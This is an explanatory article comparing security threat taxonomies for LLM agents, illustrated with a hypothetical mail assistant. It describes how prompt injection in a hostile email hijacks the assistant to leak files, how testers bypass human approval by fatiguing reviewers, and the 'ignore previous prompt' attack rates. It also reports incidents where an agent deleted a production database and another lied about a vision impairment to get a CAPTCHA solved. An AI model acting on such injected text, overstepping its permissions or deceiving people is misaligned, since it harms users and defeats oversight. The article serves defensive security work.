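# Threat taxonomies for LLM agents: goal hijacking, data leakage and human over-trust

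## LLM agents and the basic terms of computer security

An LLM agent is a large language model that software runs in a loop. The model plans a step, calls a tool such as a web browser or a mailbox, receives the result, and repeats this until it has finished its user's task. An agent's errors can do more harm than bad text from a chatbot, because the agent can also send the text to somebody, delete a file or spend money. Security bodies, companies and researchers have therefore drawn up threat taxonomies, which sort these dangers into kinds and which developers use as checklists when they design or review a product. Three of the kinds are goal hijacking, in which an attacker turns an agent away from its user's task; data leakage, in which sensitive information reaches a person or place that should not have it; and over-trust, in which people trust an agent more than its reliability warrants.

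Most of the vocabulary is older than language models, and an imaginary mail assistant can illustrate it. The assistant reads its user's inbox, searches the user's files, and drafts replies, which it sends after the user clicks "approve".

### Once round the loop

Suppose a customer wants to know a delivery date, and the user asks the assistant to reply. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the steps that follow for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, though the tools here are different. The software around the model, called the harness, first assembles a prompt, which is a text containing the developer's standing instructions, a description of each tool, and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model can then write either a final answer for the user or a request for a tool call. Here it writes a short plan and requests the newest messages in the inbox.

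The harness opens the inbox, since the model cannot, then appends the messages to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. On the second pass, the model requests a file search for the delivery schedule, and the harness appends the results. On the third pass, the model requests the send tool, with a recipient and a draft filled in. The harness then stops and shows the user the draft and a send button. When the user clicks the button, the harness sends the reply and appends a confirmation. The model has nothing more to request, so it tells the user that the reply has been sent. A single user request can take hundreds of tool calls.

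This division of labour matters for security because the model only produces text, while the harness and the tools hold the passwords and carry out the actions. A limit meant to hold whatever the model writes therefore has to be enforced by the harness or the tools, and it may not cover all of them. For instance, Codex's restrictions on file and network access apply only to the command-line tool that Codex supplies. Bolin points out that tools a user adds through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting external tools to agents, have to enforce their own limits.

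An agent remembers earlier parts of a session because the harness puts the previous messages and tool results into the prompt again when the user makes another request. If this history approaches the maximum length the model can handle, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide from a non-profit community that publishes widely used lists of security risks, distinguishes this short-term memory from long-term memory, which outlasts the session. If the mail assistant saves a note that a certain customer likes short replies, that note can enter a prompt next month, as can anything else that ends up in the notes.

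By the third pass the prompt contains the words of the developer, the user, the customer and whoever wrote the delivery schedule, plus the model's own earlier output. The model receives all of this as a single sequence of tokens, the numbered fragments of text that it processes. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the manual for a popular software library, a chat looks like a list of separate messages, each with a role such as "user", but software converts the list into one sequence, with special marker tokens to show where each role's part begins. The roles are meant to indicate priority. In Codex's initial prompt the order, from highest priority to lowest, is system, developer, user, assistant. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) says that text returned by a tool should inform the model but not command it.

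But the markers are only more tokens in the same stream, and nothing in the format forces a model to obey them. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) traces many of the security weaknesses in LLM applications to data and instructions reaching the model through the same channel. It compares this to the flaw behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

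### Threats, vulnerabilities and failure modes

Security writers distinguish between threats, vulnerabilities, attacks and harm, which are near-synonyms in everyday speech. Some of the clearest definitions are still those in a Microsoft memo, *The threats to our products* (Kohnfelder and Garg, 1999). It defines a threat as any potential occurrence, "malicious or otherwise", that can have an undesirable effect on a system's resources. A vulnerability is the "unfortunate characteristic" that makes the threat possible, and an attack is what an intruder does to exploit it. In one of the memo's examples, an eavesdropper records a debit from a bank account and replays it to the bank's server, which is vulnerable because it does not check whether messages arrive in sequence. Harm is the resulting loss, in this case the money taken from the account.

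Government publications use the word *threat* more loosely. NIST's glossary entry collects more than twenty wordings from them. One, "potential cause of an unwanted incident", is close to the Microsoft memo's usage. Another equates a threat with the likelihood or frequency of a harmful event, which most people would call a risk. Two lists of "threats" may therefore list different kinds of things.

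"Vulnerability" has a narrow sense and a wide one. NIST's glossary entry for *vulnerability* includes one definition that covers only errors in software. Others include weak procedures and controls, and allow for a weakness being triggered by accident. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability*, from a centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws, uses the wide sense. It defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate a security policy, with causes that include design decisions, configuration and unexpected interactions between systems. Discussing agents requires the wide sense, because much of what goes wrong with them comes from parts that each work as intended.

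A failure mode is a way in which a system can go wrong, with or without an attacker. Suppose the mail assistant searches for a customer's contract, finds two customers with the same surname, and attaches the wrong customer's contract. A confidential document has then gone to a stranger without any attack. This would also count as a threat under the memo's phrase "malicious or otherwise", so the two terms overlap. "Failure mode" emphasizes how the system misbehaves, while "threat" emphasizes what could cause harm.

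These lists contain threats rather than bugs. One threat to the mail assistant is that an outsider obtains a private file through it. A designer can identify this threat before anyone has written code, because the assistant is designed to read strangers' mail, open files and send messages. Several vulnerabilities could expose the file. The file search might ignore the permissions on a shared folder, which is a bug with a simple fix. The send tool might accept any address, which somebody will have chosen deliberately because people do write to new correspondents. The approval window might show the first few lines of a draft and leave out the attachment. The model might also treat a sentence in an email as an order, in which case there may be no faulty code to correct. Fixing the file search would leave the other three weaknesses open, so the threat would stay on the list.

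Kohnfelder and Garg recommended working from threats in the design to vulnerabilities in the implementation. This exercise is now called threat modelling. OWASP borrows four questions for it from the Threat Modeling Manifesto: what the team is working on, what can go wrong, what to do about it, and whether the team did a good enough job. A taxonomy mostly helps answer the second question.

### Confidentiality, integrity, availability and STRIDE

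The traditional way to sort threats is by the security property they damage. Microsoft's article *Threat Modeling* defines the three best-known properties. Confidentiality means data is available only to the people intended to have it. Integrity means only appropriate people change data and system resources, and only in appropriate ways. Availability means systems are ready when people need them and perform acceptably. NIST's glossary includes a definition from US law that covers the same three properties and places personal privacy under confidentiality.

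All three properties apply to the mail assistant, though integrity applies less directly. A reply that sends a private contract to an outsider breaks confidentiality, and an email that sets off an endless task breaks availability. Integrity in its older sense protects data from improper changes, but a hijacked assistant may leave every file unchanged. NIST extends integrity to the system's behaviour, counting it as a violation when an attacker makes an AI system work against its intended objectives and produce output that serves the attacker. NIST also adds a fourth attacker's goal, "misuse enablement", for people who get round the restrictions a system's owner has placed on its use.

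STRIDE, the checklist in the 1999 memo, makes finer distinctions, and its name is an acronym for six threats. Adam Shostack, who helped Microsoft's product teams with threat modelling, published a chart that pairs each threat with the property it violates. Microsoft had previously asked developers to brainstorm, and Shostack reports that brainstorming works a lot better with some structure. The right-hand column here applies the six threats to the mail assistant.

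| Threat | Property it violates | What it could mean for the mail assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication (knowing who someone is) | A stranger writes under the name of the user's manager |
| Tampering | Integrity | Someone alters a file that the assistant will later search |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation (being unable to deny an action) | No record shows whether the user approved a reply |
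| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | A reply carries a private contract to an outsider |
| Denial of service | Availability | An email sets off a task so long that the assistant stops responding |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation (having permission to act) | A stranger with no account gets the assistant to search the user's files |

A single attack on an agent can fall under several rows. The stranger who gains use of the file search probably wants it for information disclosure. A user who clicks "approve" without reading does not clearly fit any row. Kohnfelder and Garg put this kind of conduct outside the six categories, in a closing list of threats that software cannot completely address. That list includes administrators who browse untrusted websites while logged in with full privileges, often with no bad intent. OWASP separately argues that STRIDE and similar methods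 are rooted in traditional software vulnerabilities and need extending before they fit AI.

### Prompt injection and jailbreaking

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions its operator or user did not intend. According to Wikipedia, the programmer Simon Willison coined the term in September 2022, and Jonathan Cefalu of the company Preamble had reported the weakness to OpenAI that May as "command injection". Willison chose the name by analogy with SQL injection, so he applies it only to attacks that work because an application joins untrusted text to a trusted prompt written by its developer.

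The attack is direct when the attacker is the person using the system. For example, an employee might type a message meant to override the developer's rule that the company's mail assistant must never write to outside addresses. The attack is indirect when the instructions arrive in content that the agent reads, such as an email or a web page. Kai Greshake and colleagues described this form in 2023. An indirect attacker needs no account and never uses the assistant, and NIST observes that in many such cases the victim is the system's own user. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), from CAISI, a US government centre for AI testing and standards, uses "agent hijacking" for indirect attacks that cause an agent to take harmful actions.

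A jailbreak is an attack in which the user tries to get the model to break its rules. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and a user who wants the mail assistant to write a fraudulent letter might present the request as role-play to get past the refusal. Any harm falls on whoever receives the letter, and the user's own inbox and files are not at risk.

People constantly confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, as Willison (2024) complained. He objected that an earlier edition of NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, misclassified jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection. The 2025 edition instead puts both jailbreaks and direct prompt injection under the broader heading "direct prompting attacks", but it also lists jailbreaking among the techniques that an outsider can plant in a web page or document. The overlap is probably unavoidable, since "injection" describes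 how the text gets in, "jailbreak" describes which rules it breaks, and one piece of text can do both. For an agent, it is more useful to ask whether the attacker is the user or somebody else.

### One hostile email

The mail assistant has access to private data, reads content from strangers, and can communicate with the outside world. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" because it exposes a system's data to theft. The same page discusses a rule from Meta that an agent should not run without supervision, such as a person's approval, if it handles untrustworthy input, can reach sensitive systems or data, and can also change things or communicate externally. The mail assistant's "approve" button provides this supervision.

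Now a hostile email arrives. It looks like a supplier's query about an invoice, but it contains a passage, perhaps invisible on the screen, that addresses the assistant instead of the user. When the user asks the assistant to deal with the morning's mail, the harness adds the email to the prompt with everything else. Goal hijacking occurs if the assistant abandons the user's task and follows the email's instructions, for example by drafting a copy of the message to everyone in the address book. Data leakage occurs if the assistant finds a contract in the user's files and its text is sent to the attacker in a reply. This is also exfiltration, which means leakage that an attacker causes deliberately. Over-trust occurs if the user, having seen hundreds of sound drafts, approves this one without reading it because they assume the assistant is always right.

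## How the main threat lists are made and what they contain

A designer who wants to look up that hostile email can choose from at least seven published documents, but most of them use different names for it, partly because they list different kinds of things. OWASP's guide to agents lists threats, and its two Top 10s pick out the risks that contributors consider most serious. Microsoft collects failure modes, NIST classifies attacks, and MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, catalogues attackers' techniques. The evidence also varies. Some entries rest on interviews and professional judgement, while one list draws partly on more than six thousand recorded incidents.

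### Seventeen threats and six questions

OWASP published *Agentic AI* in February 2025 and updated it to version 1.1 that December. Most of the document's contributors work for companies, including SAP, Intuit, Palo Alto Networks and Zenity, which sells security for agents. The reviewers included people from NIST and the Alan Turing Institute. The contributors drew on earlier taxonomies by NIST, the Cloud Security Alliance (an industry body), academics and vendors, and did not count incidents. They started from a diagram of a typical agent, with its model, tools, memory and data sources, and used it to find threats. They chose not to use an established method such as STRIDE or MAESTRO, a newer extension of STRIDE to agents, partly because such methods can discourage newcomers.

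Most of the attack scenarios are invented, such as one in which an attacker manipulates a booking agent's tool call so that it reserves 500 seats instead of one. A few are real. In one case, someone planted a destructive instruction in the code repository of Amazon's programming agent, Q. Amazon unknowingly shipped it in an update that affected thousands of developers, but the instruction failed to run as intended.

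The guide covers only threats that are new with agents or that agents change, and it refers readers elsewhere for the rest. This boundary is not very firm. The guide says that supply-chain attacks, which arrive through outside components, need no new entry because OWASP's list for LLM applications already has one, but its own table includes "Supply Chain Compromise" as T17.

The numbers T1 to T17 are labels, not a ranking. To find which threats apply, a reader answers six questions about the agent, and each "yes" adds the threats linked to that question. The right-hand column gives the answers for the mail assistant, assuming it keeps notes between sessions.

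| OWASP's question, shortened | Threats that a "yes" brings in | The mail assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Does the agent work out its own steps towards a goal? | T6 Intent breaking and goal manipulation; T7 Misaligned and deceptive behaviours; T8 Repudiation and untraceability | Yes: it chooses to read the inbox and then search the files |
| Does it rely on stored memory for decisions? | T1 Memory poisoning; T5 Cascading hallucination attacks | Yes: it keeps notes about customers |
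| Does it act through tools, system commands or integrations? | T2 Tool misuse; T3 Privilege compromise; T4 Resource overload; T11 Unexpected remote code execution and code attacks; T16 Insecure inter-agent protocol abuse; T17 Supply chain compromise | Yes: it opens mail, searches files and sends replies |
| Does it rely on authentication to verify users, tools or services? | T9 Identity spoofing and impersonation | Yes: it works inside the user's account |
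| Does it need people in order to function? | T10 Overwhelming human-in-the-loop; T15 Human manipulation | Yes: the user must click "approve" |
| Does it rely on several interacting agents? | T12 Agent communication poisoning; T13 Rogue agents; T14 Human attacks on multi-agent systems | No |

Fourteen threats remain after the last answer. The designer can probably rule out two more: T11, because the assistant runs no code, and T16, if the assistant's tools are built in and so use no protocol such as MCP.

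In a worked example similar to the mail assistant, the guide describes an "enterprise copilot" connected to a user's email, files and calendar. Under T6, the user asks for a summary of the inbox, and instructions in one of the emails cause the copilot to chain its tools together and send data out. Under T7, the copilot does much the same but still gives the user a correct summary, so nothing looks wrong. T8 is the lack of a log that would show what happened.

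An attack can persist in the assistant's memory. If a hostile email plants a false note there (T1), the note could cause a leak every time the user opens the assistant, even long after the user has deleted the email. T5 is called an attack, but it can start with the assistant's own mistake. For example, the assistant might invent a refund rule, save it, and treat it as fact the next month.

The damage depends largely on the copilot's tools. In OWASP's example of T2, an attacker gets the copilot to search the user's data for something sensitive and put it in a calendar invitation addressed to the attacker, and the copilot has permission for every step. T3 covers permissions that are wrong to begin with, such as a file search that returns documents its user should not see. T4 includes the endless task described earlier under availability. In an example of T17, the copilot silently loads a poisoned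 prompt template from a remote source. T9 concerns attribution, because whatever a hijacked assistant sends goes out under the user's name.

The "approve" button makes T10 and T15 relevant. In the copilot example of T15, the hijacked copilot replaces a supplier's bank details with the attacker's, and the user believes the answer and makes the transfer. OWASP's copilot example omits T10, which appears instead in an example about expense claims. There, an attacker triggers thousands of low-priority approval requests until the reviewers approve a fraudulent claim without proper scrutiny. A designer who only copied the copilot example would miss T10, but could find it by asking the question about people.

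Goal hijacking is T6, although OWASP also describes "agent hijacking" under T2. Over-trust falls under T10 and T15. Both involve an attacker, so a user who has got used to clicking "approve" does not quite match either. Data leakage has no number of its own. In the copilot example, data reaches an attacker under T1, T2, T3, T6, T7 and T17, each time as a consequence of the listed threat. If the assistant attaches the wrong customer's contract by mistake, the leak has no obvious place on the list.

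### The Top 10 for agents

In December 2025 OWASP also released a shorter list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications. OWASP (2025) said the list took more than a year to produce and drew on input from over 100 researchers, practitioners and companies. Two of its three leaders, John Sotiropoulos and Ron Del Rosario, had also led the longer guide. According to slides by Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, the list was meant to be driven by real incidents and exploits, combined with expert views, and the public consultation included NIST, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, Airbus and JPMorgan.

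The launch post by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* gives examples of six of the ten risks. The short descriptions here follow Sotiropoulos's slides.

| Risk | What happens | Example in the launch post |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent goal hijack | Somebody else's text changes what the agent is trying to do | EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot |
| ASI02 Tool misuse | The agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way | Amazon Q |
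| ASI03 Identity and privilege abuse | The agent acts with more authority than it should have | None |
| ASI04 Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | A component from outside alters the agent's behaviour | GitHub MCP exploit |
| ASI05 Unexpected code execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code | Auto-GPT |
| ASI06 Memory and context poisoning | Planted falsehoods steer the agent in later tasks | Attack on Gemini's memory |
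| ASI07 Insecure inter-agent communication | An attacker forges, alters or replays messages between agents | None |
| ASI08 Cascading failures | One fault spreads through connected agents | None |
| ASI09 Human-agent trust exploitation | People approve harmful actions because they trust the agent | None |
| ASI10 Rogue agents | A compromised or misaligned agent works against its purpose | Replit |

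Sotiropoulos and colleagues write of the whole list that "these are not theoretical risks". The post gives little to check for the four risks without an example, including ASI09, the entry for over-trust. In Sotiropoulos's illustration of ASI09, which names no company, a copilot reports that it has verified a supplier payment against policy, but a poisoned memory entry has influenced the check, and a finance worker approves the fraudulent payment.

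The six examples are also not equally strong evidence of real attacks. The security firm Positive Security demonstrated the Auto-GPT attack as research, and the instruction planted in Amazon Q did not work. Replit's programming agent deleted a production database after inventing a maintenance task for itself, with no attacker involved. OWASP also classifies two of the examples inconsistently. In the version of its longer guide released the same month, it puts both Amazon Q and Replit under supply-chain attacks, while in the Top 10 it puts them under tool misuse and rogue agents.

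A single attack can involve several of the ten risks in sequence. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes a chain in which goal hijack leads to tool misuse, then to cascading failures, and finally to human over-trust. The hostile email could fall under three entries: ASI01 when the assistant adopts the email's instructions, ASI02 when the assistant fills in the send tool, and ASI09 when the user approves the draft. The attacker ends up with the leaked data, but data leakage again has no entry of its own. TechRepublic highlights the list's principle of "least agency", which means giving an agent only as much autonomy as it needs for safe, limited tasks.

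### The Top 10 for LLM applications and its incident data

OWASP's older Top 10 covers anything built on a language model, including both chatbots and agents. The project began in 2023 (OWASP, 2024), and OWASP published the latest edition in August 2026 (OWASP, 2026).

Earlier editions relied on expert consensus. The ranking in the new 2026 edition is based 75% on a community vote and 25% on incident data, according to *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* by the security vendor CyberSaint. The project collected 7,714 security incidents involving LLMs, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify.

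Prompt injection stayed at number one because voters put it first and the vote carried three quarters of the weight. On incident records alone, it would have dropped out of the top ten. CyberSaint reports that OWASP attributes the low ranking in incident records to a "defense effect", in which years of work on defences have reduced the number of successful attacks without making systems any less exposed. That is plausible, but people who write up incidents may instead be recording what was lost and not how. An injected email that exposed a contract would then count as a disclosure. Nobody can distinguish between the two explanations using the totals alone.

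The entry for data leakage, "sensitive information disclosure", stayed in second place. For this entry, the votes closely match the records, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Of the lists discussed so far, this is the first with an entry that clearly covers the assistant's mistake with the two customers' contracts.

The largest moves were in excessive agency, which rose from sixth to third, and improper output handling, which fell from fifth to tenth (Constantin, 2026, *The hardest AI security problems*). SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* describes excessive agency as a system having more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs. The mail assistant would have excessive agency if it only answered existing customers but could send to any address. Improper output handling occurs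 when a program passes the model's output to another program without checking it. Supply-chain risks and the poisoning of data and models each fell one place, to fourth and fifth, according to ReversingLabs, another security vendor.

In OWASP's announcement (2026), Michael Bargury of Zenity says that expert opinion matches incident records most clearly on excessive agency. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, sees the change as a reason to put limits outside the model. According to Constantin, Wilson recommends read-only tools, requests that carry the user's own limited permissions, a policy check between the model and other systems, and human approval for anything hard to reverse. She also points out that Wilson works for a security company. Bargury also works for one, and it sells protection for agents.

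The closest entry to goal hijacking in this ranking is prompt injection, the usual means of causing it. Another entry, excessive agency, affects how much a hijacked agent can do. The closest entry to over-trust is "misinformation", which ranked ninth in the 2025 edition. Sotiropoulos describes it as false but credible output that misleads users, and it needs no attacker.

OWASP's *Securing Agentic Applications V2* (2026), published on 10 November, gives advice on designing, building and defending agents. OWASP also published a two-part guide to data security that month. Neither replaces the threat lists. For people who work with several lists at once, OWASP's *Resources Library* includes a "crosswalk" that connects 51 vulnerabilities from four source lists to other organisations' security frameworks.

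### Microsoft's failure modes, before and after a year of testing

Microsoft's taxonomy comes from its AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own AI systems to find weaknesses. According to Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025), the team developed version 1.0 by cataloguing failures from its tests of Microsoft's agents, asking other groups in the company to vet the results, and interviewing outside developers of agents. The white paper itself, *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, lists only the interviews and the internal review as key stages. Much of this version was informed prediction, and the team later called it "largely forward-looking".

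Version 1.0 classifies failures as security or safety failures, and as novel or existing. A security failure damages confidentiality, integrity or availability. Microsoft classifies these failures by their effect, so an accidental leak of a customer's contract would count as one even without an attacker. A safety failure harms users or society, for instance when a system gives some users worse service than others without being instructed to. A failure is novel if nobody has observed it in generative AI without agents. Failures in the messages between agents are novel, while hallucination is an existing failure that matters more once an agent acts on it.

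Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* announced version 2.0 in June 2026 and gave four reasons for the update. First, open-source agent software had spread quickly. OpenClaw, launched that January, had collected more than 336,000 stars on GitHub, and an audit soon after launch found 512 vulnerabilities in it. Second, MCP had become the usual way to connect tools, and during 2025 the public CVE catalogue of software flaws gained 99 entries for MCP-related software. Third, agents that operate a computer through its screen had gone into production. Fourth, the team had a year's experience of attacks on deployed systems.

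The new version adds seven categories:

- Agentic supply chain compromise, in which a plugin, tool description or prompt template from outside carries hostile instructions in ordinary language, with no malicious code.
- Goal hijacking, in which instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent without taking it over completely.
- Inter-agent trust escalation, in which a compromised agent claims a false identity or extra permissions and the coordinating agent does not check.
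- Visual attacks on computer-use agents, in which something on the screen looks harmless to a person but contains instructions for the agent.
- Session context contamination, in which data planted early in a session biases later steps, none of which looks suspicious alone.
- MCP and plugin abuse, in which, for example, a malicious server overrides the behaviour of a trusted one.
- Capability or architecture disclosure, in which the agent reveals its tools, the structure of its prompt, or the rules that decide when it must ask for approval.

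Version 1.0 already covered goal hijacking in a sense, since it had a category for agent compromise. The team now separates how an attacker gets in from what the attacker wants the agent to do. Over-trust is closest to "human-in-the-loop bypass", an older category for attacks that get round an approval step. Disclosure of capabilities is a leak about the agent itself. Testers needed such details before they could carry out many of the most damaging attacks, and often they only had to ask the agent. Theft of a user's data appears mainly as the outcome of other failures, as in OWASP's lists for agents.

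The red team exploited the bypassing of human approval more consistently than any other failure. Testers wore users down with requests, or split a harmful action into steps that each seemed too minor to review. Several attacks ran from an outside input to a serious result with no human action after the user had started the agent. These findings are better evidence than interviews because they come from working systems. However, Microsoft reports frequencies in words such as "very high", without the number of tests or successes, so no one can properly compare the failure modes with each other or the results with those of other teams. The team also states that the year's findings falsified some of its predictions, but does not identify them in its announcement.

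### NIST, MITRE and the national agencies

The 2025 edition of NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* surveys research literature and sorts attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Its broad definition of integrity covers goal hijacking, and it counts data theft as an attack on privacy. It has no separate class for users' excessive trust because it classifies attacks on AI systems.

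MITRE's ATLAS grew out of a 2020 project to catalogue security failures in AI, which Microsoft says it carried out with MITRE and 11 other organisations. It follows the format of ATT&CK, MITRE's widely used catalogue of what intruders do in ordinary computer networks. A tactic is an attacker's goal at a given stage, such as getting in or taking data out, and a technique is a way of achieving it. ATLAS would break the hostile email down into a sequence, with prompt injection as a technique near the beginning and exfiltration as a tactic near the end. This suits people who investigate or rehearse attacks. It is less useful for the wrong contract, because that mistake involves no attacker with steps to trace.

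In May 2026 six cyber agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Britain and New Zealand issued *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, which is mainly advice to organisations that want to use agents. *Operationalizing the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Trent, 2026) summarises its main themes as treating each agent as a separate party with its own identity, starting with low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive data, keeping permissions and possible damage small, and maintaining human oversight. Organisations should also expect unexpected behaviour until methods for evaluating agents mature. The mail assistant, for example, might start with questions about opening hours, with its own login and no access to contracts.

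In a personal blog, Trent matches the agencies' advice to OWASP's ten risks. For example, Trent pairs human control over high-impact decisions with goal hijack, and separate cryptographic keys for each agent with identity and privilege abuse. The matches are Trent's own, but they suggest that an organisation could use OWASP's list to understand each risk and the agencies' advice to find a first precaution against it.

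### The lists side by side

The lists agree on a good deal, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it may appear because they share people and sources. Apostol Vassilev, who leads NIST's work on adversarial AI, reviewed OWASP's longer guide and sat on the expert board for its Top 10 for agents. Pete Bryan, who led Microsoft's taxonomy, sat on the same board. OWASP's guide draws on NIST's work, and Sotiropoulos and colleagues report that Microsoft's failure modes refer to OWASP's guide. The main check from outside this group is the incident records behind the 2026 LLM list, which conflicted with the experts' assessment of prompt injection.

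The lists differ most clearly on data leakage. It ranks second on the list for LLM applications in general, but neither of OWASP's lists for agents has an entry for it. The agent lists mostly describe how something goes wrong, and leakage can result from many of these failures. A team that used only an agent list could therefore check every entry without considering which data its agent might reveal by accident.

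| List | What an entry is | Main evidence | Goal hijacking | Data leakage | Over-trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP's guide to agents, version 1.1 | Threat | Earlier taxonomies and expert judgement | T6, partly T2 | No entry; a result of several threats | T10 and T15 |
| OWASP's Top 10 for agents | Selected risk | Expert judgement and example incidents | ASI01 | No entry; a result of ASI01 and ASI02, among others | ASI09 |
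| OWASP's Top 10 for LLM applications, 2026 | Ranked risk | Community vote (75%) and 6,639 incidents (25%) | Prompt injection, first; excessive agency, third | Sensitive information disclosure, second | Closest is misinformation, ninth in the 2025 edition |
| Microsoft's taxonomy, version 2.0 | Failure mode | Interviews, internal review and a year of red-team tests | Goal hijacking | Mainly a result; capability disclosure covers details of the agent itself | Human-in-the-loop bypass |
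| NIST's taxonomy, 2025 | Class of attack | Research literature | Integrity violation, often by indirect prompt injection | Attacks on privacy | No class |
| MITRE ATLAS | Attacker's tactic or technique | Reported attacks and researchers' demonstrations | Prompt injection and the steps after it | Exfiltration | No separate tactic |
| National agencies' guidance, 2026 | Recommended practice | Agencies' judgement | Human control over high-impact decisions | Start without sensitive data; limit permissions | Human oversight |

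## Goal hijacking, or turning an agent away from its user's task

In 2022, "goal hijacking" meant making a language model print a phrase chosen by the attacker. *Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, 2022) used the term for attacks on applications built on OpenAI's GPT-3. Each application combined a developer's instruction, such as "correct the grammar", with the user's text. The attacker, who had only an ordinary user's access, typed text telling the model to ignore the developer's instruction and print the phrase, and the attack succeeded if the phrase appeared.

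Perez and Ribeiro tried this on 35 prompts from OpenAI's page of example applications and found that small details greatly affected the success rate. Putting a ten-character separator before the attack raised the rate from 43.6% to 58.6%. Attacks using a harmless phrase succeeded 70.0% of the time, compared with 49.3% for "Kill all humans". The rate was only 13.8% on text-ada-001, the most resistant of the five models, and 58.6% on text-davinci-002, the newest. Perez and Ribeiro suggested that more capable models might be more vulnerable, but this pattern has not held up in later tests. They treated stealing the developer's instructions as a separate attack, "prompt leaking", which succeeded at most 23.6% of the time.

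With agents, the attacker is usually an outsider whose text arrives in an email or a web page, and the new goal is usually an action. This makes hijacking harder to define than when the goal is to display a phrase, which anyone can check on the screen, because logs don't record an agent's goal.

### What has to change

CAISI avoids the problem because it defines agent hijacking by the agent's behaviour. In its tests, an agent counts as hijacked if it completes the attacker's task, whatever else it does. OWASP instead describes T6 as an attack on the agent's planning and objectives. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* also refers to the agent's goals in its short description of ASI01, the equivalent entry in OWASP's Top 10. The entry Microsoft added in version 2.0 also refers to them.

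| Definition | How the attacker gets in | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, "agent hijacking" | Malicious instructions in data that the agent reads | The agent takes unintended, harmful actions |
| OWASP T6, "intent breaking and goal manipulation" | Prompt injection, compromised data or malicious tools | The agent's objectives, planning or reasoning |
| OWASP ASI01, "agent goal hijack", as Palo Alto Networks describes it | Manipulated natural-language input | The agent's intended goals, which can lead to stolen data, altered output or a hijacked workflow |
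| Microsoft 2.0, "goal hijacking" | Instructions that seem to belong to the task | The agent's final goal, without full compromise of the agent |

In all four, an attacker redirects an agent from its user's task to another aim. CAISI's version is the easiest to test, since a program can check whether the agent sent the email or ran the script. T6 is the broadest, and some of what it covers hardly involves a new goal. In one of OWASP's scenarios, an attacker traps an agent in endless self-analysis so that it cannot make decisions. "Denial of service" describes this better, since the agent stops working for its user without starting to work for the attacker.

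Microsoft's version of goal hijacking is the narrowest. It is meant for attacks that alter one task while the agent otherwise works normally. For example, a supplier's email might add a "verification step" to the handling of an invoice, and the step sends the invoice to a stranger. The mail assistant still handles every other message correctly, and the extra step looks like part of the job. If an attacker instead rewrites the assistant's standing instructions and can direct everything it does, that is a compromise of the agent. The distinction matters after an attack, because the owner of a compromised agent has to distrust everything it has done since, while the owner of a hijacked one may only need to find one bad task.

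### Injection, tool misuse and misalignment

Prompt injection is a method of attack, and goal hijacking is one possible result. In *SoK*, a survey of prompt injection attacks, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) define an injection by how it works, as attacker's text that overrides the instructions of an application or a user, and they record the attacker's goal separately. An injection can fail, or it can make a model reveal its developer's instructions without affecting the user's task.

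Hijacking can also happen without any injected text. In July 2026 the security firm Manifold Security published an attack on Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the agent's browser extension waits for the user to click before it runs one of nine built-in tasks, but does not check that the click is real. Another extension can forge the click and make Claude read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. CAISI's definition would exclude this attack because no data contained malicious instructions, but the agent is still working on a task that its user did not request. It seems more sensible to call this a hijack and record the forged click as the cause.

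Tool misuse is harder to separate from hijacking. In OWASP's example of the booking agent that reserves 500 seats instead of one, the attacker changes a number in a tool call. The agent is still trying to book a seat for its user, so its goal is arguably intact. But OWASP's definition of tool misuse (T2) explicitly includes "agent hijacking" and refers to CAISI's article, and its definition of T6 also lists agent hijacking as a common approach. The overlap is understandable, because most hijacked agents also misuse a tool, but it means two people could classify the same incident differently while both following the guide. One way to decide is to ask whether the user would recognise the task the agent was working on. If so, and only the way of doing it was wrong, T2 fits better.

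Misaligned behaviour (T7) involves no attacker. The agent breaks a rule in order to finish its own task, and the Replit agent that deleted a database is an example. OWASP is inconsistent on this point. Its summary table lists T7 as arising "without direct malicious input", but the longer description in the same document begins with attackers who exploit prompt injection. The examples there mostly fit the table. In one, an agent needed a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep machines out, and got help by falsely claiming to have a vision impairment. An investigator who finds only the harmful action may be unable to tell T6 from T7, because the difference lies in what the agent had read beforehand. If the log of that input is missing, the investigator may never be able to tell.

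### Four hard cases

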